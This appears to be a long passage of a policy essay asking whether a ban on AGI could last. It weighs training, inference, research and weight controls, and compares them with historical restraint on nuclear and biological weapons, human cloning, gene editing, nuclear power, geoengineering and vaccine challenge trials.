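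Aguirre would also allow people to combine several AI components with ordinary software, provided they could understand and control the result. No component would be close to AGI, but he says the whole could be highly general and highly capable. He would not call it AGI, because his definition also requires autonomy. If AGI only has to match human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, some of the systems he would permit might qualify, depending on whether they could do the tasks themselves or only when people made the important decisions.

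Narrow tools can stay narrow if developers have reasons to keep them that way. But companies would save time and wages by removing human decisions, so a ban that permitted powerful tools would have to counter that incentive.

### Drawing out ability and creating it

These methods differ mainly in whether they create new abilities. Distillation mostly spreads abilities that a stronger model already has. Scaffolding and longer reasoning mostly help a model do more reliably what it can already do some of the time. Training on better data or with better methods can produce abilities that no existing model has, and so could repeated rounds of amplification and distillation. Narrow systems can acquire new abilities, but only within their own fields.

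A ban on large training runs would do much more to prevent the development of new abilities than to prevent people from making better use of existing ones. The available evidence suggests that progress from better use of existing abilities has limits. Even with the improved harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored well below Astra, and Davidson and colleagues found that many techniques work only once a model is large enough.

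Nobody knows how much more ability can be drawn out of existing models. A model that fails at a task with one harness may succeed with another, so a failed test is weak evidence that the ability is missing. If today's best models needed only better memory and coordination to match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, a ban on training would already be too late. The longer governments wait to impose a ban, the more capable the models already in circulation will be.

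### When models do AI research

The distinction between drawing out a model's existing abilities and creating new ones is less useful when developers use models for AI research. A developer could use a model, without changing its weights, to invent better training methods, which could then produce a more capable model within the legal limit.

METR found that the use of AI in research explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that AI models have begun to speed up AI development. Scher and colleagues warned that algorithms found by such models could make up for limits on hardware, so governments would have to control the running of these models as well as their training.

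Suppose that under a cap on training compute, methods improve by a factor of 1.3 each year, or about 14 over a decade. If AI doubled the pace of research, a decade would bring two decades' worth of improvement, a factor of about 190. A cap that would have delayed AGI for 35 years at the original pace would delay it for only about 17.

Faster research might not speed up progress this much. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a cap would block large experiments whether people or models ran them. AI would help most with improvements that small experiments can reveal, or that nobody has found because there are too many possibilities to check.

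AI would also make a ban on research harder to enforce. The MIRI draft relies on interviews and informants, which suit a field with a few thousand skilled people. If models did most of the research, projects would need fewer people and inspectors would have fewer potential informants. They would learn more from monitoring how chips were used.

### What a ban would have to cover

A durable ban on AGI would therefore have to cover more than training.

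| What governments would control | Why | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The computing used to run models | To limit long reasoning, large groups of agents and automated AI research | Slower or dearer services, and closer monitoring of legitimate users |
| Research on general AI | To keep better methods from making the training limits obsolete | Less scientific freedom, and the loss of some useful discoveries |
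| The release of model weights | To keep others from improving a model after its developer has lost control of it | Less outside research and competition, and more power for a few companies |

Controls on running models would probably be the hardest to accept. Scher and colleagues call them more invasive than controls on training, because businesses and individuals use models all the time. They may also be harder to enforce. Ord explains that developers benefit from having all the chips for a training run in one place, whereas they can spread inference across many sites. A government might limit only very large uses, but it would still need a way to tell an AI research project from an ordinary business with many customers.

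Controls on research would have to deal with sudden discoveries as well as steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Other approaches to AI might need far less computing than neural networks, so a limit based on computing would not stop them. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They want to keep the restrictions narrow, but many methods are useful for both specialised and general systems.

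Controls on weights would work only for models that nobody has released yet. Once people have downloaded a model, no government can reliably recall it, and Aguirre notes that users can usually remove its safety measures. Davidson and colleagues add that many more people can afford to improve a model than to train one. But Ord thinks open weights will matter somewhat less if high performance depends on expensive inference, since a free copy of a model does not include the chips to run it.

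Governments could avoid some of these controls by setting a lower training limit. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", which means applying protective measures before a model reaches the dangerous level, to allow for later improvements. For example, if governments thought 10²⁵ FLOP was the safe maximum, and expected later techniques to improve a model as much as 20 times the training compute would, they would set the limit at 5 × 10²³. A lower limit would also rule out some useful systems, and it would not affect larger models that already exist.

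Officials could also regulate abilities directly. Ord suggests testing models on the assumption that users will spend heavily on inference. Officials would then also have to test models with good scaffolding, and repeat the tests whenever the scaffolding improved. Such tests can reveal that a model has become dangerous, but only after someone has trained it. They would also have to cover models that companies use only internally, because a developer could otherwise make large advances without outsiders knowing.

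## Weapons that states gave up or limited

A lasting ban on AGI would require governments to forgo what might be a great military advantage. They have faced similar decisions about weapons, so the history of weapons is a fairer test of premise 4 than the history of products that only companies wanted.

States can show restraint by never creating a weapon, by keeping it from spreading, or by not using it. Only the first corresponds to preventing AGI. If a treaty confined AGI to two countries, or if its owners never switched it on, somebody would still have built it.

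### Nuclear weapons

Nobody prevented the creation of the atomic bomb. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, scientists around the world knew by the start of the Second World War that a bomb was possible in theory. Britain, the United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union began programmes, and the United States succeeded in 1945. If it had held back, one of the other countries would probably have succeeded later.

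Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have gone much better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them within about a decade, but today only nine do. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Sixteen of them launched one (seventeen according to another summary of the paper), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Some counts of programmes that states undertook or considered go up to 38. South Africa went furthest in giving up its weapons, building a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantling it in the 1990s (Wellerstein, *Proliferation, Nuclear*).

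Alliances explain many of these decisions. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that West Germany could not have joined the Western alliance in 1954 without renouncing nuclear weapons. It adds that the bomb would have made Japan, South Korea and Taiwan less secure by turning their neighbours against them. These countries also had American protection, so they had some of the bomb's benefits without owning one. Sweden's decision is harder to explain this way because it gave up an advanced programme in the 1960s without belonging to an alliance, although its leaders could hope that the United States would help them anyway.

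Inspections helped because they let a country that didn't want nuclear weapons show its rivals that it wasn't building any. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to open their nuclear plants to inspectors. Bunk, a history website, calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier", since France and China stayed out, as did six countries with active weapons programmes. The treaty therefore can't be the only reason countries held back.

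Suppliers also made the bomb harder to build by restricting the means of producing fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pressured South Korea into canceling its purchase of a French plant that could have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel.

This record is more encouraging for limiting the number of countries with AGI than for keeping that number at zero. Of Bleek's 31 countries, 21 never acquired the bomb. If each had independently had a 21 in 31 chance of abstaining, the probability that all 31 would have abstained is about 6 in a million. The decisions were not independent, but this weakens the precedent further. Several countries abstained because an ally already had the bomb, and no country could abstain from building the first AGI for that reason.

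On the other hand, these governments gave up a weapon they knew would work. No government knows whether AGI would work, so governments may be less tempted to build it.

### The Baruch Plan

After the war, the American government briefly considered giving up its atomic bombs. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that ordinary inspections would not be enough. According to *The failed plan to centralize the nukes*, the committee wanted an international authority to take over the world's supply of uranium and thorium, starting at the mines. The United States would give up its weapons once the controls were in place.

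Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the committee's proposal relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch added penalties that no country could veto and presented the revised plan to the United Nations in June. The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons before agreeing on controls. Each side was asking the other to take the greater risk first. The talks had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

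Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, their distrust of each other had grown since early 1945, and by mid-1946 American officials had given up whatever hope they had. But Zaidi and Dafoe stress that this was a single case, and that a proposal most people would normally have thought naive became official policy.

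The plan failed partly because the United States already had the bomb. If the Soviet Union had accepted the plan, it would have stopped its own work while the Americans still had their bombs. Negotiators could avoid this problem with AGI by reaching an agreement before anyone built it, though whoever led in AI would still have an advantage. But they would then have no equivalent of Hiroshima, which had shown everyone what the bomb could do.

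### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it banned all members from developing, producing or stockpiling a whole class of weapons. Several states had already created such weapons and agreed to give them up. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The United States lost little by this, since it had nuclear weapons, and germs act slowly and can spread to the attacker's own troops.

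The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

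This is strong evidence that a great power can break an unverified ban for most of two decades. Laboratories and fermenters that make vaccines can also make biological weapons, so even inspectors might have missed a lot of violations.

The violation seems to have achieved very little militarily. There is no good evidence that the Soviet Union ever used these weapons in war. It could not use them to deter anyone while it denied having them, and they did not change the nuclear balance. Other countries could therefore survive the deception without matching it. But if a secret AGI project gave its owner a decisive advantage, a single successful violation could matter more than decades of compliance by everyone else.

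### Weapons that states left unbuilt or undeployed

The closest precedents for preventing AGI are weapons that states could have built and didn't. In each case, though, they may simply have decided that the weapon was not worth having. Several kinds of evidence help to tell the difference:

- whether the armed forces asked for the weapon
- what officials wrote about its usefulness in documents they expected to stay secret
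- whether another weapon could do the same job
- whether work stopped because of a treaty or before there was one

The most extreme example is a 10,000-megaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed in 1954 (Wellerstein, 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). It would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and a 1,000-megaton bomb would have set it off. Government advisers were shocked, and one said the larger bomb would contaminate the Earth. Teller's laboratory still worked on the smaller one for several years and planned to test a prototype in 1956, but the test never took place.

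The US Air Force later studied bombs of up to 1,000 megatons. Its staff concluded that using one "might be feasible but not desirable", because lethal radioactivity might spread beyond the enemy's territory and even a test might be impractical. They reached this judgement in secret, four years before any treaty restricted such bombs, which suggests they objected because the bomb would not be useful. But it was not useful partly because it endangered everyone else, and a similar danger could be a reason not to build AGI.

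Bombs of 50 to 100 megatons are a better example of restraint, because powerful people wanted them. Strategic Air Command made a 60-megaton bomb its top priority in 1957. The Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb in 1961, and in March 1963 the US Defense Department formally asked for the largest bomb that a B-52 could carry. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of that year prohibited tests in the atmosphere, and nobody could have tested such a bomb underground, so President Kennedy gave up the bomb in order to sign the treaty.

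He gave up little by doing so. A 100-megaton bomb weighs roughly ten times as much as a 10-megaton bomb but destroys only about 4.6 times the area, because the blast radius grows with the cube root of the yield. Ten of the smaller bombs would therefore destroy more than twice as large an area for the same weight. In secret, Defense Department officials still thought very large bombs were significantly better against deep bunkers, and the United States kept special test casings ready for a decade in case the Soviets broke the treaty. Very large bombs were harder to use than smaller ones, and by 1960 the American arsenal had a total yield of some 20,000 megatons, twice that of Teller's bomb. Wellerstein concludes that neither country rejected these bombs out of shock at their size.

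Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. *Death Dust* (Potter, Bidgood and colleagues) examines programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Iraq, and a possible one in Egypt. The Americans, Soviets and Iraqis tested such weapons, but there is no evidence that any country deployed them. The material had to emit strong gamma rays and have a half-life of several weeks to about a year, so it was difficult to produce and any stockpile would weaken over time.

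The American programme lacked a convincing mission and lost its funding to chemical and nuclear weapons. Soviet officials also had better alternatives, and the weapon's main advocates left. Health and safety played only a minor part in the Soviet decision. Britain lost almost all interest when it tested its first nuclear bomb in 1952. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a draft ban only long after their programmes had ended, and it never won enough international support, so a treaty cannot explain any of these outcomes.

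Potter and colleagues also note that American intelligence did not know about the Soviet programme, and that supporters of the American one rarely cited foreign threats to win support for it. A weapon may be easier to abandon when nobody knows that a rival is working on it. American and Chinese AI companies, by contrast, publish their results and compare them every few months.

Nuclear-powered aircraft could have stayed in the air for days without refuelling. The United States spent about $1 billion on them over 15 years and flew a reactor on board a bomber, though the reactor did not drive the engines. Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961 because a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect. A crash could have scattered radioactive material, and shielding the crew added enormous weight. Long-range missiles and bombers refuelled in flight could carry out most of the same missions.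 The government had tried hard to build the aircraft, so this was mainly a failed project and is poor evidence of restraint.

Abandoned weapons attract less attention than deployed ones, so historians may have missed better cases. In the known cases, states generally gave up a weapon when they had something else that served the same purpose, which fits the Mechanize founders' claim about substitutes.

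### How AGI compares

The table compares these weapons with AGI on five features that affect how easy restraint is. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Technology | Military advantage | Substitutes | Visible and scarce inputs | Civilian profit | Telling compliance from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | An ally's weapons, for some states | Yes, fissile material | Moderate, from nuclear power | Fairly easy with inspectors |
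| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Nuclear and chemical weapons | No | Large, from medicine and biotechnology | Very hard |
| Bombs of 50 megatons or more | Small, beyond that of existing bombs | Several smaller bombs | Yes | None | Easy if the bomb needs an atmospheric test |
| Radiological weapons | Small | Chemical and nuclear weapons | Partly, since the best materials come from reactors | None from the weapon itself | Hard before testing |
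| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Moderate if they had worked | Missiles and refuelling in flight | Yes | Little | Easy once they flew |
| AGI | Possibly decisive | Narrow AI, for some purposes | Yes for now, because of chips | Enormous | Fairly easy for large training runs, hard for small ones and research |

None of these weapons offered both a decisive military advantage and large civilian profits. Nuclear weapons are the closest to AGI in military importance, and states built them. Biological weapons are more like AGI in the civilian uses of their underlying technology and in how hard it is to detect cheating, and one of the most important members of the treaty banning them violated it.

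Civilian profit matters because the government was the only possible customer for the superbomb and the nuclear aircraft, and work on them stopped when it lost interest. Private companies are developing AI with their own money, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, so governments would have to actively stop them.

Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country has enough to retaliate after any attack. A superpower in that position can accept a limit without becoming much weaker. They see no obvious level at which more capable AI would stop being useful, so a country might always gain by exceeding an agreed limit.

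One difference favours restraint, however. A bomb in storage is fairly safe for its owner, but an AGI might not be.

### Whether chips resemble fissile material

Supporters of chip controls can compare chips to fissile material. The basic principles of an atomic bomb have been public for decades. Designers also need skills learned through practice, but the main obstacle is usually getting the material, which is produced in large, expensive plants that inspectors can monitor. AI developers likewise share many methods openly but depend on chips from a few factories. Governments could therefore count and track the chips, as MIRI's draft agreement proposes, without suppressing every idea.

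In two respects, the case for controlling chips is stronger than the analogy suggests. Advanced chips are harder to make than fissile material. North Korea has produced both plutonium and enriched uranium despite poverty and heavy sanctions, while China still cannot make a chip with its own EUV machine. Chips also wear out within years or decades, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

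But AI chips are far more widespread than nuclear reactors, with many millions of chips in the world and only a little over 400 power reactors. Most reactors run on uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, which cannot be used in a bomb without much further enrichment. The same AI chips, however, can serve customers and train a prohibited model on the same day, with no physical change. Inspecting a data centre might also expose the secrets of thousands of businesses, while inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's other industries or its army.

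The computing power needed for a given AI capability is also less stable than the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that a country could make a bomb from roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and physics limits how far better designs can reduce that amount. AI developers have at times cut the computing power they need to a third of the previous year's level. If bomb designers could do the same with uranium each year, about 100 grams would be enough after five years.

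The most important difference is that software can be copied. Every nuclear bomb needs its own fissile material, so inspectors can still limit how many bombs a country makes after it has built its first. A developer who trains an AGI can copy its weights in hours, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Chip controls could still limit how many copies ran at once, but to prevent AGI they would have to work before the first successful training run.

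## Civil technologies held back

Civil technologies with large promised benefits are a better test than weapons of whether restraint can survive the prospect of profit.

### Human cloning

In 1998 Andy Grove of the chipmaker Intel said that "whatever can be done, will be done", if not by established companies then by new ones. The physicist Richard Seed made much the same claim about human cloning that year: "If I don't do it, someone else will." Karpf quotes both men and compares them with AI executives who call AGI a near certainty.

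Researchers in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. President Clinton then suspended federal funding for research on human cloning, and nineteen European countries signed a protocol against it in January 1998. Britain banned it in 2001. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration calling on all countries to prohibit it. The US Congress never passed a general ban.

In February 2001, the cover of WIRED magazine predicted a human clone within twelve months. The president of an animal-cloning company told the magazine that somebody had probably made one already, because the procedure was "too bloody easy". A company linked to the Raelian religious movement announced a cloned baby at the end of 2002 but never produced evidence. No human clone has been confirmed in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep was born.

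Karpf thinks the people who predicted human cloning imagined a lone genius who breaks the rules, whereas real science needs laboratories, colleagues and a lot of money. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. A university team that tried to clone a person would have to lie to its ethics board, and everyone on the team would risk their career. He adds that private investors rarely pay for research when nobody can estimate the odds of success.

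Seed was wrong about the next thirty years, but cloning is a weak precedent for AGI. Few people want a clone, and most infertile couples have other ways to have children, whereas investors already fund AI research on an enormous scale. Some interest in cloning remains. Futurism's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies* describes reports that the founders of R3 Bio have promoted the idea of growing cloned bodies without brains, so that ageing people could one day have their own brains transplanted into them. The company denies any plan to clone people. MIT Technology Review investigated the company and found no evidence that it had cloned any animal larger than a rodent.

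### Heritable gene editing

At least one scientist has taken the kind of gamble that Karpf considers unrealistic. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had used a tool called CRISPR to create the first gene-edited babies, who could pass the changes on to their descendants. A court found that he and his colleagues had forged ethics documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison.

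Nobody is known to have followed him. Dozens of countries prohibit pregnancies with edited embryos, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*, and Congress bars the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering such experiments. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can instead create several embryos through IVF and choose a healthy one.

The restraint may be weakening. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three start-ups that showed an interest in embryo editing in 2025. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, but co-founder Cathy Tie then started Origin Genomics. She hopes to gather enough evidence of safety to persuade Congress to lift its ban, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). A rival, Preventive, has raised $30 million from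 investors including Sam Altman. Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu* relays reports that Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, which has looser rules. Preventive's founder says the company has no current plans to start pregnancies and will publish its results before considering any trials.

The technology has also improved. In June, researchers at Columbia University edited early human embryos with base editing, a newer technique that is often better than older CRISPR methods (The Irish Times, *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions*, 2026). The Adam Smith Institute's *The implications of designer babies* reaches much the same conclusion as Seed: "Since we can't stop it, we might as well embrace it."

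That conclusion is premature, since the bans have held for eight years with one known violator. But they are justified largely by the danger to the child, and every improvement in accuracy weakens that reason. A ban on AGI justified only by its dangers would have the same weakness if developers came to believe they had made it safe.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that bacteria carrying the combined DNA might cause cancer or resist antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and researchers largely complied, although no law required it.

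In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research with safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules the following year and later relaxed them as fears faded. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria, and patients could buy it from 1982.

The moratorium delayed some experiments by a year or two. Its success is good evidence that a research community can coordinate a pause, at least when the field is small and depends on a few public funders. Because Berg and his colleagues never proposed giving the technology up, it isn't evidence that researchers would accept a permanent pause.

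### Nuclear power

The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases where someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger published studies of three such cases in March 2023.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) examines nuclear power and estimates what the United States gave up by making reactors so expensive. Heninger imagines that a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, comes from reactors instead of coal. He starts from a cost of $150 per megawatt-hour for new nuclear power, of which construction makes up 80%. South Korea builds reactors for a quarter of the American cost. With South Korean construction costs, an American megawatt-hour would cost

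0.2 × $150 + 0.8 × $150 ÷ 4 = $60

Another analyst puts the achievable cost as low as $30. Heninger settles on a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour compared with coal, or $16 billion a year. The switch would also prevent roughly 20,000 deaths a year, mostly from air pollution, and about $30 billion a year in climate damage.

These figures depend heavily on the comparison with coal. If reactors replaced gas instead, there would be almost no direct saving and only about 2,000 fewer deaths. Coal supplied just 20% of American electricity by 2022, so the imagined switch would have to replace all of that coal power. South Korea's low costs may also be partly due to wages and repeated use of the same designs, which looser American regulation would not reproduce. Heninger himself calls the financial costs of nuclear power highly disputed.

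Different people blocked nuclear power in different countries. In the United States, local protesters stopped individual plants, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a larger effect by repeatedly tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost 9 times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Heninger does not know whether the commission had no reason to care about cost or whether activists intended the increase. Italian voters rejected nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011, after Fukushima. The German government decided in 2011 to close its reactors. Closing half of them cost the country about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year.

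Germany shut its last reactors in April 2023, but the trend away from nuclear power has partly reversed elsewhere. Belgium's parliament repealed its planned phase-out in 2025. In the United States, demand from data centres has led large technology companies to support nuclear power (Jamison, 2026, *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*). The US government is speeding up approvals, although reactors often take ten to twenty years to develop, according to AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*.

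The nuclear revival has opponents. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) defends the radiation-safety rules against critics who consider them too strict, and *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) warns that public opposition could obstruct new plants. But the companies' interest in nuclear power suggests that decades of restraint can weaken when the reward grows.

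### Geoengineering

Aircraft could cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' second *Resisted Technological Temptation* study (2023) estimates that this would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and, by mid-century, prevent $1–10 trillion a year in climate damage. Side effects, such as weaker solar power and perhaps poorer harvests, would probably cost $100 billion a year or less. Even with the least favourable of these figures, the benefits would be about nine times the costs.

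But no single government would receive those trillions. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain on the order of $10 billion a year beyond what its existing climate policies achieve. Oil companies might protect their market but would risk a public backlash, and a coastal city could build sea defences for the same price or less. Most of the benefit also lies in the future. Because the particles would take effect within months or years, a government can wait until warming becomes more harmful and still use them.

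Scientists did the most to hold back solar geoengineering. Before 2006 they treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate and journal editor, broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing over 50 a year. Researchers tried twice between 2010 and 2023 to test solar geoengineering outdoors, but neither experiment took place. Most climate scientists opposed the idea, so public funders rarely supported it, and environmental groups campaigned against each experiment.

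Governments say they need evidence of safety before they will use geoengineering, and opponents prevent the experiments that might supply it. This makes the restraint unusually stable. The lack of experiments also weakens the study's claim that geoengineering is much less risky than unchecked warming, since nobody has measured geoengineering's risks at scale.

Harvard University abandoned its planned solar geoengineering experiment in 2024. But a year later, a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor tests, and a private company, Stardust, raised about $60 million to develop the technology. No country has deployed it.

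### Vaccine challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers wait for some volunteers to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they infect volunteers deliberately, so the trial needs fewer people and takes about two months. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates what the world lost by not using this method early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

The ordinary trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines began in July 2020 and took four months, so challenge trials starting at the same time would have saved two months. In a more extreme scenario, researchers would have ignored medical ethics and exposed volunteers directly to sick people in March 2020, saving six months. Heninger then divides an estimate of the pandemic's total cost to the United States evenly over 25 months.

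| | Two months saved | Six months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Cost avoided in the United States | $0.8–1.8 trillion | $2.4–5.3 trillion |
| American deaths avoided, from the even spread | 90,000–110,000 | 260,000–340,000 |
| American deaths avoided, from death rates before and after vaccination | 20,000 | 60,000 |

Heninger multiplies the American costs by 4 and the deaths by 6 to estimate worldwide losses of trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives. The two methods of estimating deaths give results that differ by a factor of about five, and he considers both results too low. A separate study, reported in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, estimated that challenge trials would have saved one to eight months.

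The two-month scenario also requires very fast preparation. Researchers have to grow the virus to medical standards and find a safe dose, which Heninger says typically takes 12 to 18 months, with a minimum of 8. Moderna's vaccine existed by mid-January 2020, so 8 months of preparation and a two-month trial would have produced results in November, when the ordinary trials finished. The six-month scenario would not have needed this preparation, but Heninger calls it very speculative because factories might not have been ready and people might have trusted the vaccine less.

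He attributes the delay mainly to ethics boards, which review medical research before it begins. A board can lose its reputation by approving a trial that kills someone but gets little credit for one that succeeds, and researchers cannot appeal its decisions. The manufacturers could have earned billions of dollars by launching earlier, and 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part. Researchers eventually ran one challenge trial, after several vaccines had won approval.

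Ethics boards had approved dozens of challenge trials for other diseases, so they were delaying coronavirus trials without rejecting the method itself. The delay also depended on the circumstances of the pandemic. In 2024 the European Union and the vaccine coalition CEPI agreed to fund a project that will use challenge trials to test new coronavirus vaccines.

### Who would have gained

The sums in these studies exaggerate how tempted anyone was, because much of the benefit would have gone to people who had no say in the decision. A power company, for example, is not paid for the lung disease it prevents. It is therefore unclear whether the temptation was nearer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (Korzekwa, 2023), a summary of the three studies, calls this exaggeration the biggest reason to doubt them.

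AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create, so they have a stronger reason to resist a ban. This difference and the number of cases in which somebody made the technology anyway both limit what any of the cases can show about AGI.

| Technology | Main obstacles | First example | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Laws, ethics boards, lack of funding | None confirmed | No confirmed clone in 30 years |
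| Heritable gene editing | Laws and fears about safety | 2018 | One known violator |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' own moratorium | Before the moratorium | A delay of a year or two |
| Nuclear power | Regulators, governments and voters | 1950s | Little building in some countries, a lot in others |
| Geoengineering | Scientists and environmental groups | None at full scale | No deployment |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Ethics boards | After the first vaccines | A delay of months |

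Of these cases, only cloning and geoengineering resemble never building AGI. In the others, people limited the use of a technology that already existed. Italy, for example, rejected nuclear power, while France came to get 70% of its electricity from reactors.

American companies started almost no new nuclear reactors between the late 1970s and 2013, yet computing, medicine and most other fields continued to progress. One valuable industry can therefore stagnate while technical research as a whole continues. A world that held back only AI would still meet the condition in conditional inevitability, which is that such research continues.

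### Why the record may understate restraint

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often others have chosen restraint because they remember the technologies that arrived. New weapons and broken treaties are memorable, but projects cancelled at the planning stage get little attention, if they are recorded at all.

When a government drops a promising technology because of its risks, historians may also misread the decision and assume the government knew the technology would never work. Maas accepts that this explanation is sometimes right, but in a few cases he finds real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. He has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint and abandonment, though many need much more investigation.

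Some of his civil examples had nothing to do with danger. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Weaving was about five thousand years old when the flying shuttle was introduced in 1733. Both cases show that a useful technology can be absent for a long time, but people eventually adopted both technologies. These cases are poor evidence that anyone could suppress a technology as famous as AGI.

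Maas is probably right that many cases are missing. But a missing case supports his conclusion only if the technology was feasible and somebody had strong reasons to want it. Most plans are bad, so most abandoned ones would not meet both conditions.

### Why it may overstate restraint

A list of technologies that people held back leaves out those they tried and failed to stop. AI Impacts' collection is titled *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, so it includes only cases where restraint succeeded, at least for a time. A fair sample would also include failed prohibitions, such as the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s and the many bans on recreational drugs, which people make in hidden laboratories anyway. Nobody has counted how many times people have attempted restraint. If all 160 of Maas's candidates proved genuine, they would be impressive among 200 attempts but much less so among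 2,000.

Many of the cases are also recent. If governments banned 50 technologies and each ban had a 5% chance of failing in any year, about 11 bans would still be in force after 30 years. A list of only those 11 would show a combined 330 years of unbroken restraint, but after another 30 years only about two would be left.

Human cloning illustrates the same problem. If the chance of a first clone had been 2% in every year since Dolly, there would be a 55% chance that none had appeared by now. Over two centuries, the chance of seeing none would fall below 2%. Thirty years without a clone is therefore too short a period to tell a permanent barrier from a temporary one. Even the longest case in AI Impacts' studies, nuclear power, goes back only about sixty years.

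Lists of simultaneous inventions have the opposite bias, so neither kind of list can show how often restraint works. To find out, a historian would have to choose technologies based on what people knew at the start about their value and danger, then record what happened to each.

### What helped in the past and is weak in AI

Maas does not expect restraint on AI to be easy. He identifies three features that seem to have helped people abandon technologies in the past and are absent or weaker in AI.

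A technology is easier to hold back when it takes a long time to develop, the reward is uncertain, and there are no profitable products along the way. Human cloning is an example, because a half-finished method has few customers. AI companies, by contrast, sell each model they make on the way to AGI, so they don't have to persuade investors to wait for the final result.

Control by a single institution can also hold a technology back, because that institution can decide to end a project. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, dropped a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. No single company has that power over AI today. DARPA's decision also shows that such restraint may not last, since AI research recovered and later attracted far more money.

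The last feature is public aversion. Recent polls and votes on data centres suggest that it has grown stronger since Maas wrote in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Korzekwa's account of nuclear power suggests that such opposition can matter a great deal once regulators share it. But hundreds of millions of people use the products that the public worries about.

Korzekwa adds that inspectors can easily recognise a nuclear plant under construction, whereas a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. He also notes that most past technologies did more harm the more people used them. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a policy that prevents most plants prevents most of the waste. But a policy meant to prevent AGI would fail if it stopped 99 projects and missed one.

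### How far the record should move a reader

AI Impacts concludes that human-level AI could be feasible and still not be created. The cases support this modest claim and contradict Grove's belief that valuable technologies always arrive promptly. Scientists, regulators and voters have all held back technologies that others wanted, in some cases for decades and despite considerable losses.

The cases should have less effect on someone who thinks AGI is only likely. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that any attempt to prevent AGI would fail within fifty years. If the historical record is twice as probable when lasting restraint on AGI is feasible as when it isn't, the odds of failure fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, lowering the probability to about 82%. The factor of two is a guess, but a much larger one would be hard to justify when so many of the cases are selectively chosen, recent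 or unlike AGI.

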